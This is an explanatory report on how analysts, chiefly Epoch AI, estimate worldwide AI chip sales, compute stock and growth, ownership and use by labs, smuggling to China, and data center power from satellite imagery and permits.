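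The split between models is also rough. The January table shows AMD shipping about 52,000 MI300As in the last quarter of 2024, although Epoch AI's methodology describes shipments of that chip, which was designed mainly for scientific computing, as declining by then. These errors have a limited effect on world totals because AMD's estimated sales are much smaller than Nvidia's. In the third quarter of 2025 they were about 200,000 H100e, less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

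Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and chooses between other analysts' counts. The analysts roughly agree that Huawei shipped 400,000–450,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. For 2025 they disagree about both the total and the mix of chips. The next table converts their counts using the ratios that Epoch AI's estimates imply for each chip.

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Approximate H100e |
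|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both together | | at most 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, while Huawei was still using logic dies from TSMC. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the year, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, excludes both Bernstein's figure and the Commerce Department's, so Epoch AI is in effect assuming that SemiAnalysis is about right. Epoch AI warns in its table that the unit ranges for Huawei are "relatively unprincipled" and shouldn't be taken too literally.

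Cambricon is the easiest of the Chinese companies to check because its annual report gives unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI estimates how many were Siyuan 590s, its main AI chip, by subtracting the small "edge" chips made for use outside data centers. Revenue from edge chips was 3.39 million yuan, and Epoch AI calculates a price of 471 yuan each from the previous year's figures. That implies sales of about 7,200 edge chips, leaving about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Even if the edge chips had sold for half that price, the Siyuan 590 estimate would fall by only about 7%.

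Dividing Cambricon's data center revenue by those 110,000 chips gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan, or $8,500. This fits press reports of a market price of 60,000–80,000 yuan, if large customers received discounts. The 2024 estimate can be checked against the share of sales to Cambricon's largest customer, thought to be ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the 25,000 Siyuan 590s that year, or about 80%, and the largest customer provided 79% of Cambricon's revenue.

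### From uncertain inputs to an interval

Epoch AI combines the ranges for its inputs by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result is the median estimate, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

Suppose Google spent $11–13 billion on v6e chips, each chip cost $1,600–1,900 to make, and Broadcom's margin was 50–65%. Combining the lowest spending with the highest cost and margin gives 2.0 million chips, and the opposite combination gives 4.1 million. All three inputs are unlikely to be at these extremes at once. If they vary independently and each range is a 90% interval, the simulation gives a 90% interval of about 2.3 to 3.6 million chips. Most of that spread comes from the margin, so better information about Broadcom's profits would narrow it more than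 better information about manufacturing costs.

Most of Epoch AI's intervals are wider than this, typically spanning a factor of about two, according to its guide to the data. The intervals for Nvidia's chips are narrower. For example, Epoch AI estimates 444,000 to 609,000 B200s for the first quarter of 2025.

The simulation assumes that the formula is right and that the input ranges are wide enough. Its results also depend on whether errors in different quarters are independent. If Epoch AI overestimated the price of a Blackwell in one quarter, it probably did so in the others too, so the errors wouldn't cancel when the quarters are added.

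If Epoch AI had undercounted Blackwell chips by as much as its intervals allow in every quarter up to October 2025, the total would be 2.97 million. Nvidia disclosed three million, just above that maximum, even though it is the company Epoch AI knows best. The median estimate was only 15% too low. For Trainium2, the disclosed figure fell outside the original range of two to three million. Readers should probably treat the published intervals as minimum estimates of the uncertainty, especially for companies that have never disclosed a count.

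### Packaging and memory as a check

Analysts can check sales estimates based on revenue against production because chips depend on parts and processes that few companies supply. One bottleneck is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's packaging process. Multiplying the number of CoWoS wafers allocated to a designer by the number of good chips per wafer gives an upper limit on how many chips that designer can ship. Supplies of logic wafers and high-bandwidth memory set similar limits.

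Epoch AI's *FAQ* for its AI Chip Components explorer describes estimates of how much of each input the leading designers used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* (2026) explains how these estimates are calculated from the number of chips, so they aren't independent evidence for that number. Comparing them with the production that TSMC and the memory makers report can test it, since the designers can't have used more than was produced.

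Memory purchases could also help separate sales of the H100 and H200, which can't be separated by revenue, partly because SemiAnalysis gives both chips the same price. An H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than an H100, so at the $10–20 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes, a million H200s would require roughly $0.6–1.2 billion more in memory purchases than a million H100s.

Production and sales can still differ for months. By early March 2026, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China and then reportedly stopped while it waited for import approval from Beijing, according to IFP. An estimate based on packaging would count those chips immediately, while one based on revenue would count them only after Nvidia sold them. Packaging forecasts also go out of date when chip designers change their orders. Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast for Trainium2 was close, but one accurate forecast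 is weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable.

### Customs records and smuggling

Customs records show where chips go, which chip designers' financial accounts mostly don't. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page lists an AI Chip Imports explorer, released on 27 October 2026. Epoch AI combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate each country's share of AI computing power.

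Customs officials classify goods by standard codes, and none of the codes is specific to AI chips. Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, which covers computer parts. As Tom's Hardware pointed out in 2025, analysts can't tell AI servers from cheap laptops by the codes alone. They must look for further clues, such as unusual prices or sudden growth on a particular route. Customs records also give values in dollars, so converting them to chip counts requires the same uncertain prices as the revenue models.

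Both countries in a trade record it, so a mismatch between their records can point to smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the $3.2 billion difference were all H100 servers at about $35,000 per GPU, it would equal roughly 90,000 H100s, or fewer if the buyers paid a premium.

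The mismatch isn't proof, because countries often record goods in transit differently, and the importer may list where a server was made while the exporter lists where it went next. False declarations can also hide chips from both sets of records. In June 2026 Malaysian officials found 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). They had been declared as ordinary computer components.

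Estimates of total smuggling therefore draw on other evidence and vary widely. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. On the assumptions above, the Malaysian mismatch would account for about a seventh of that median.

A year earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and card listings about 400. This implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS called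 the data "patchy and likely unreliable". For example, several sellers could be advertising the same chips, or chips they hadn't yet obtained.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, took a narrower approach, using six months of government records and counting only chips named in documents and trade data. It says its count almost certainly understates the real volume. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. That figure covers all of Megaspeed's imports, so it isn't a smuggling total.

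These smuggling estimates change the count of who has the chips but not the world total, because Nvidia had already counted the smuggled chips as sales to buyers elsewhere. Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026, four months after it began publishing estimates of chip sales.

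## The world total, its growth, and who owns and uses it

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but gives no interval. The estimate may be slightly low, because Nvidia's October 2025 disclosure implied 0.9 million more H100 equivalents than Epoch AI's sales model had found. A total of 21 million would be just as plausible.

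Epoch AI estimates that sales through June 2025 came to about 12 million H100e, and its *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year. Multiplying the two gives a total of roughly 31 million H100e at the end of June 2026. Because the 12 million is rounded, the total could be anywhere from 30 to 33 million, and errors in the sales estimates widen that range further.

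### Shares by designer

Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other rows below come from the chip counts and conversion ratios in earlier sections.

| Designer | H100e sold through 2025 | Approximate share |
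|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over 13 million | two-thirds |
| Google | almost 4 million | a fifth |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | 0.9 million | 5% |
| Huawei (since 2024) | 0.7 million | 4% |
| AMD, Cambricon and Amazon's older chips | 1 to 1.4 million, by subtraction | 5–7% |

Google's share has probably risen since. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 million H100e. All designers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If total sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they reached about 8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, and TPUs made up about a quarter of them.

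Epoch AI announced a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Nvidia's figures in that release ended in October 2025, so most of the increase to 20 million in May reflects a single quarter of sales rather than four months of growth.

Many of the 20 million were not yet running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use, which leaves 12 to 16 million in operation. CoreWeave, a neocloud, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. A delay of one quarter therefore seems the better guess for a well-run cloud company.

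### Doubling times of 10, 7 and 9 months

Epoch AI has published three growth rates that appear to conflict. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual growth factor), so an annual growth factor of 2.3 means doubling every 10 months.

| Published | What the trend measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | stock of Nvidia chips since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
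| January 2026 | quarterly sales of all tracked designers since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| October 2026 | quarterly sales of all tracked designers since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

The January result is a trend fitted to the compute sold in each quarter, according to the method quoted by Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. It is easy to mistake for growth of the stock, because Epoch AI described it as growth in "total available computing capacity".

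The change from 7 to 9 months comes almost entirely from 2023. In Epoch AI's January table, Nvidia's sales barely grew during 2022, from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. By the fourth quarter of 2023 they had risen nearly sixfold, to 450,000, as the H100 replaced the A100 and the release of ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. In the fourth quarter of 2024 they were about 1.24 million, 2.8 times the figure a year earlier, counting each Blackwell as 2.53 H100e.

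Epoch AI finds the same pattern for all designers, with growth of roughly 6-fold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since. One year at 6-fold and two at 2.5-fold average 3.35-fold a year, almost exactly the January figure. Growth therefore slowed around the beginning of 2024. The longer doubling time published in October 2026 is not evidence of a new slowdown that year, because a trend that starts in 2024 excludes the 2023 surge.

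Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that this slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. The data ended in July 2026, a quarter before Nvidia's first revenue from Rubin chips.

A long-term trend fitted to the database's total would also partly reflect its expanding coverage. Epoch AI explains that coverage begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. In the January table, Amazon, AMD and Huawei first appear in early 2024 with 232,000 H100e, a quarter of all sales recorded for those three months. Total sales rise 73% from the previous quarter, while combined sales by Nvidia and Google rise 30%.

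The oldest of the three figures, 2.3-fold a year, is lower partly because Epoch AI measured the trend from 2019, so the average includes several years of slower growth before the surge. It also measures a stock, which responds more slowly than sales when demand suddenly accelerates. The figure covers only Nvidia, but that probably isn't why it is lower, since Nvidia's sales rose about as fast as the total in 2023.

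### How stock and sales grow at different rates

Over one year, if no chips retire, the stock grows by this factor:

growth of the stock = 1 + (sales during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. These growth rates and a stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 imply about 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2023, so the stock grew almost fourfold in 2024. The stock grew faster than annual installations in 2025 because the earlier surge had made annual sales very large compared with the few chips already installed.

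If annual sales then grew 2.5-fold every year, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in the first year, and its growth rate would get closer to 2.5-fold each year after that. The 2.6-fold increase in the year to mid-2026 fits this pattern. Even if annual sales stopped growing, the stock would still grow by two-thirds in the first year and by 40% in the second.

### Retirement and failure

Epoch AI thinks an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years, though estimates vary widely. Its totals don't subtract retired chips, but this has made little difference so far. If every chip sold before 2023 had been retired by the end of 2025, the loss would have been about 280,000 H100e in the January table, or 1.4% of 20 million. The total also leaves out Nvidia chips sold before 2022, many of which would be near the end of their service lives.

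Breakdowns could matter more because they also affect new chips. If 5% of working chips failed permanently each year while sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the working stock would be about 5% smaller than the cumulative count. At a 10% failure rate, it would be about 10% smaller.

Ignoring retirement will cause much larger errors if growth slows. Suppose annual sales stayed at their 2025 level of about 13 million H100e, and every chip lasted four years. By the end of 2030, the cumulative count would be 87 million H100e, but only 53 million would still be in service.

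At recent growth rates, chips become a small part of the total long before they wear out. Epoch AI found that a chip generation usually falls below half of Nvidia's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction. Hopper took about three years. Its share was 77% when Epoch AI published that finding in early 2025, but about 40% by October, according to the sales model.

### Who owns the chips

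Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as owned by the cloud company that supplies them. It uses "owned" loosely, since some data centers belong to joint ventures and some chips are collateral for loans.

Dividing up Nvidia's sales is the difficult part. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that revenue among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against their capital expenditure. That check led it to raise Meta's recent share, for example.

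| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11–12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are Epoch AI's estimates, as reported by longform.social. That site also lists AMD as the supplier of about half of Amazon's computing power. AMD is probably a mistake for Nvidia, because Epoch AI attributes most of the compute at every hyperscaler except Google to Nvidia.

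Epoch AI calculates that the five together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a lower share, about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. Ownership became somewhat more concentrated by both estimates.

Overlapping intervals don't always make a ranking doubtful. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, the estimates for Microsoft and Meta are both too low, and correcting them wouldn't change which company ranks higher.

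### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers all the compute that five American developers use for research, training and inference, including rented chips. These are the estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
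| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts it disclosed. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this means IT power, the power drawn by the computing equipment alone, and assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. The mix matters a great deal because, on Epoch AI's power figures, a megawatt supports about 690 H100s but about 1,200 H100e of Blackwell GPUs in GB200 racks. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e. This is close to the power-based result, which gives the estimate some support, but the methods agreed less well for 2024, when the spending method gave about 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000.

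The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, but OpenAI has an interest in how its investors see a competitor. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, while 1.4 gigawatts would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic's cheaper TPU and Trainium chips, or capacity that arrived late in the year, may explain part of the gap. The two Amazon campuses suggest a minimum of 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the other chips Anthropic rents.

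The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab have wide intervals because their parent companies don't say how they divide their chips. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. The other half goes to DeepMind and to uses such as ad recommendations, but part of the cloud division's half also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers.

Epoch AI also treats OpenAI and Anthropic differently when counting the compute that cloud companies use to sell access to the two labs' models. Anthropic pays for that compute, so Epoch AI includes it, and it makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used this way, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25% and take it from about 1.5 times Anthropic's total to 1.8 times.

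### Double counting and the share of the leading developers

Most of the compute in the users table also appears in the owners table. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers. If OpenAI uses such a chip, the neocloud, Microsoft and OpenAI can all include it in their capacity. Adding Microsoft's 3.5 million H100e to OpenAI's 1.7 million would therefore count an unknown number of chips twice.

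Contracts can also move chips from one user to another between estimates. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceXAI's December 2025 total of 0.62 million H100e includes those chips, so adding it to a later estimate for Anthropic would count Colossus 1 twice.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how many chips were running. The September median estimates for the three add up to 3.5 million H100e, which is 30% of the operational total if that total was 12 million H100e and 22% if it was 16 million. It is 18% of the 20 million H100e sold. All five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38–51% of operational compute.

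The rest goes to smaller language model developers, to companies that run open models, and to image and video generation, robotics, biology and recommender systems. Meta's Instagram feed, for example, runs on its own large neural networks.

The leading developers' share has probably grown in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, though, because the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in early 2026.

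Developers' computing power can't grow faster than the world's indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. Their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

### China's share

Published figures for China differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents. By rated speed, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, though Huawei's chips may perform less well in practice.

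That estimate excludes smuggled chips. Adding the 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by then would raise China's share to between 6.5% and 13%, or about 8% using the median estimate.

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The US figure is close to the 71% owned by the five hyperscalers, but this is a coincidence, because those companies own chips in many countries and other companies own chips in the United States.

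Inventories of known AI clusters are less reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data through July 2025. It treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

These shares measure ownership. China's share of use could be higher, because Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI described such rentals as generally legal under the American export controls in force when it made its smuggling estimate, but the November 2026 rule on remote access will restrict the largest of them.

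## Measuring the capacity of a data center from outside

Chip sales estimates give little idea of where the chips are or when they start running. Outsiders can estimate both for large sites because AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI combines such images with permits and company statements in a database of AI data centers. In early December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

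### Finding and identifying a site

Most leads on data centers come from company announcements, news reports and local documents. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's campuses in Mississippi from a New York Times article. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, it also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, except for the cooling units with fans on top, the rows of backup generators beside the building and the electrical substation nearby. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

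Permits often show what a company plans to build. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center with backup generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives their number and capacity. Some applications include blueprints. Operators often buy enough generators to cover a site's peak load, but Epoch AI finds that many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup. Generator capacity alone can therefore badly understate a site's power. Grid operators also publish requests for large new connections. A few companies disclose a site's capacity themselves, as the developer Crusoe did for the Stargate campus it built in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI rents capacity from Oracle.

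### From cooling units to IT power

Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area predict fairly well how much heat a unit can remove. The next steps are:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Companies usually publish an annual average, which was 1.09 for Google in 2025. Peak PUE compares maximum capacities and is somewhat higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power would need 120 or 140 megawatts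 in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical ratio of about 1.3.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. According to the model, the towers have a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons per minute for every 4,396 watts of heat, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts.

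The Omaha result is one of two cases in which Epoch AI could obtain the true cooling capacity, and the model was almost exactly right in both. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimate was 77% to 118% of that value. These results overstate the model's accuracy because the researchers tuned it on the same reference data. They estimate that the model gets a site's IT power within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. An estimate of 100 megawatts thus means an 80% chance that the true figure is between roughly 70 and 140 megawatts.

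Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another causes far larger errors. Epoch AI at first took the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

Using several sources is safer than relying on one. For Abilene, six estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. With that estimate and a peak PUE of 1.4, the campus's eight buildings would have about 840 megawatts of IT power. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, which reports on a SemiAnalysis study, gives about 820 megawatts. The match is encouraging, but both figures could come from the same company disclosures.

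SemiAnalysis has a satellite-based model but sells it privately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method without explaining in detail how to analyze the images. Outsiders can therefore repeat Epoch AI's calculations more easily than its counts from the images.

### How much compute a gigawatt supports

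The number of chips follows from the IT power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For a GB200 rack, the combined overhead is 1.74.

In Epoch AI's power figures for OpenAI, one megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100s or 1,200 H100e of GB200s. That is about 1,450 watts per H100 and 2,100 watts per GB200. The table applies these figures to one gigawatt of facility power at a hyperscaler.

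| Step | H100 servers | GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| IT power, at a peak PUE of 1.2 | 833 MW | 833 MW |
| IT power per GPU, with its share of servers and network | 1,450 W | 2,100 W |
| GPUs | 575,000 | 395,000 |
| H100e per GPU | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| Total H100e | 575,000 | 1.0 million |

The GB200 site has 31% fewer GPUs but 74% more computing power. Nvidia's figures for 100-megawatt sites are similar, at about 430,000 Blackwell or 400,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt. Since the number of GPUs per gigawatt has hardly changed, almost all the extra compute from Rubin must come from faster chips.

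The assumptions about overhead affect the totals less than the choice of chip does, but they still matter. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the totals fall to about 490,000 and 860,000 H100e. If the gigawatt a company announces refers to IT power, the totals rise to 690,000 and 1.2 million. Pilz and colleagues use a PUE of only 1.10 for 2025, and on their assumptions one gigawatt of facility power would run about 640,000 H100s.

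Sites with a mixture of older and newer chips fall between the extremes. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that four versions of the TPU give the site 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power, or 840 H100e per megawatt. It projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site's compute will grow 4.5-fold and its power by only two-thirds.

### Checking the method at New Carlisle

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e on 23 December 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 0.66 H100e per chip, that is about 714,000 Trainium2s. The campus should be a good test of outside estimates because Amazon builds and owns it and has published its own chip counts.

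An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the true number between 510,000 and a million. The test is rather loose, because Amazon's "500,000+" for the whole of Project Rainier, including Mississippi, is compatible with every number in that range.

Amazon's October 2025 count of just under 500,000 chips is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates. At that time, Epoch AI put the New Carlisle, Indiana, site at 300,000 H100e, or about 450,000 chips, and the Mississippi site at 210,000 H100e, or about 320,000 chips. If Amazon was counting only the Indiana site, Epoch AI's estimate was about 10% too low, but if it was counting both, the combined estimate was more than 50% too high.

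Amazon's total of 1.4 million "landed" chips is more useful because it sets a maximum. The estimate of just over a million for the two campuses is below that maximum, but Epoch AI made the estimate after Amazon's disclosure, so the agreement does not count as a successful prediction.

Even a precise count from Amazon would do little to test the cooling model, because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and Epoch AI treats them as beyond the model's scope. A count for New Carlisle would probably test the other evidence instead, such as permits, completion dates and assumptions about which chips Amazon installed.

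### The largest sites since 2019

For the years before satellite tracking, the main source is the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled from public reports. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract system names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. They then checked the roughly 2,500 candidates by hand. Other entries came from the Top500 list of supercomputers, Epoch AI's database of AI models and targeted searches in Chinese. The finished dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers, each of which, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance.

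The dataset's compilers estimate that it captures only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes 43% of Meta's reported chips, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and nothing from Apple. Governments tend to publish details of their machines, while companies often keep theirs private.

The growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their 16-bit performance grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year. The power and cost trends depend on more assumptions than the performance trend. Pilz and colleagues calculated power from chip ratings for 85% of the systems, and they expect a typical cost estimate to be within a factor of three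 of the true cost.

In January 2019 the system with the most chips was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s and a power requirement of 13 megawatts. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, now called Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips, about 300 megawatts and some $7 billion of hardware. Epoch AI has since tracked the record for a single site from August 2024:

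| Date of record | Site | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
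| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

By November 2026 the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100e.

Epoch AI calculates that this record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues found a doubling time of nine months. Most of the difference comes from the machines each trend includes. The older trend includes government and university systems, the best of which grew only 1.9-fold a year. Company systems alone grew 2.7-fold a year at 16 bits. When each system is rated in its fastest format, 8-bit where available, they grew about 3.0-fold, which means doubling every seven and a half months. The newer series includes only company sites, and its H100e ratings use 8-bit speeds.

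The two datasets also define a site differently. Pilz and colleagues count chips on one contiguous campus. Epoch AI's *Data centers* also combines separate groups of buildings that share an owner or operator, usually if they are less than 10 kilometers apart, even if no network joins them. That could favor a spread-out project such as Prometheus. Growth may really have accelerated since 2024, but a trend through nine records in 21 months can't establish that with much confidence.

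Power has grown more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The two growth rates imply that compute per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.34-fold that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

The method is especially useful in China, where companies disclose little. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to one of the country's largest AI sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

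The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs have far fewer cooling towers, and AI servers generally use more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space, so they need more cooling. The four remaining buildings have enough cooling for an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on the study, says the researchers compared this estimate with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts).

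Three of the buildings appeared to be running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the blades moved in the moments between the satellite's recordings of different colors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also mentions cars parked outside one building. It estimates that the three buildings began operating in about June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026, bringing their total compute to 19,000, 41,000 and then 81,000 H100e.

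The images don't show which chips are installed, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed the same mix of chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 910Cs would be about 11% of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for a flagship campus. But the sales figures are uncertain, so this is only a rough check.

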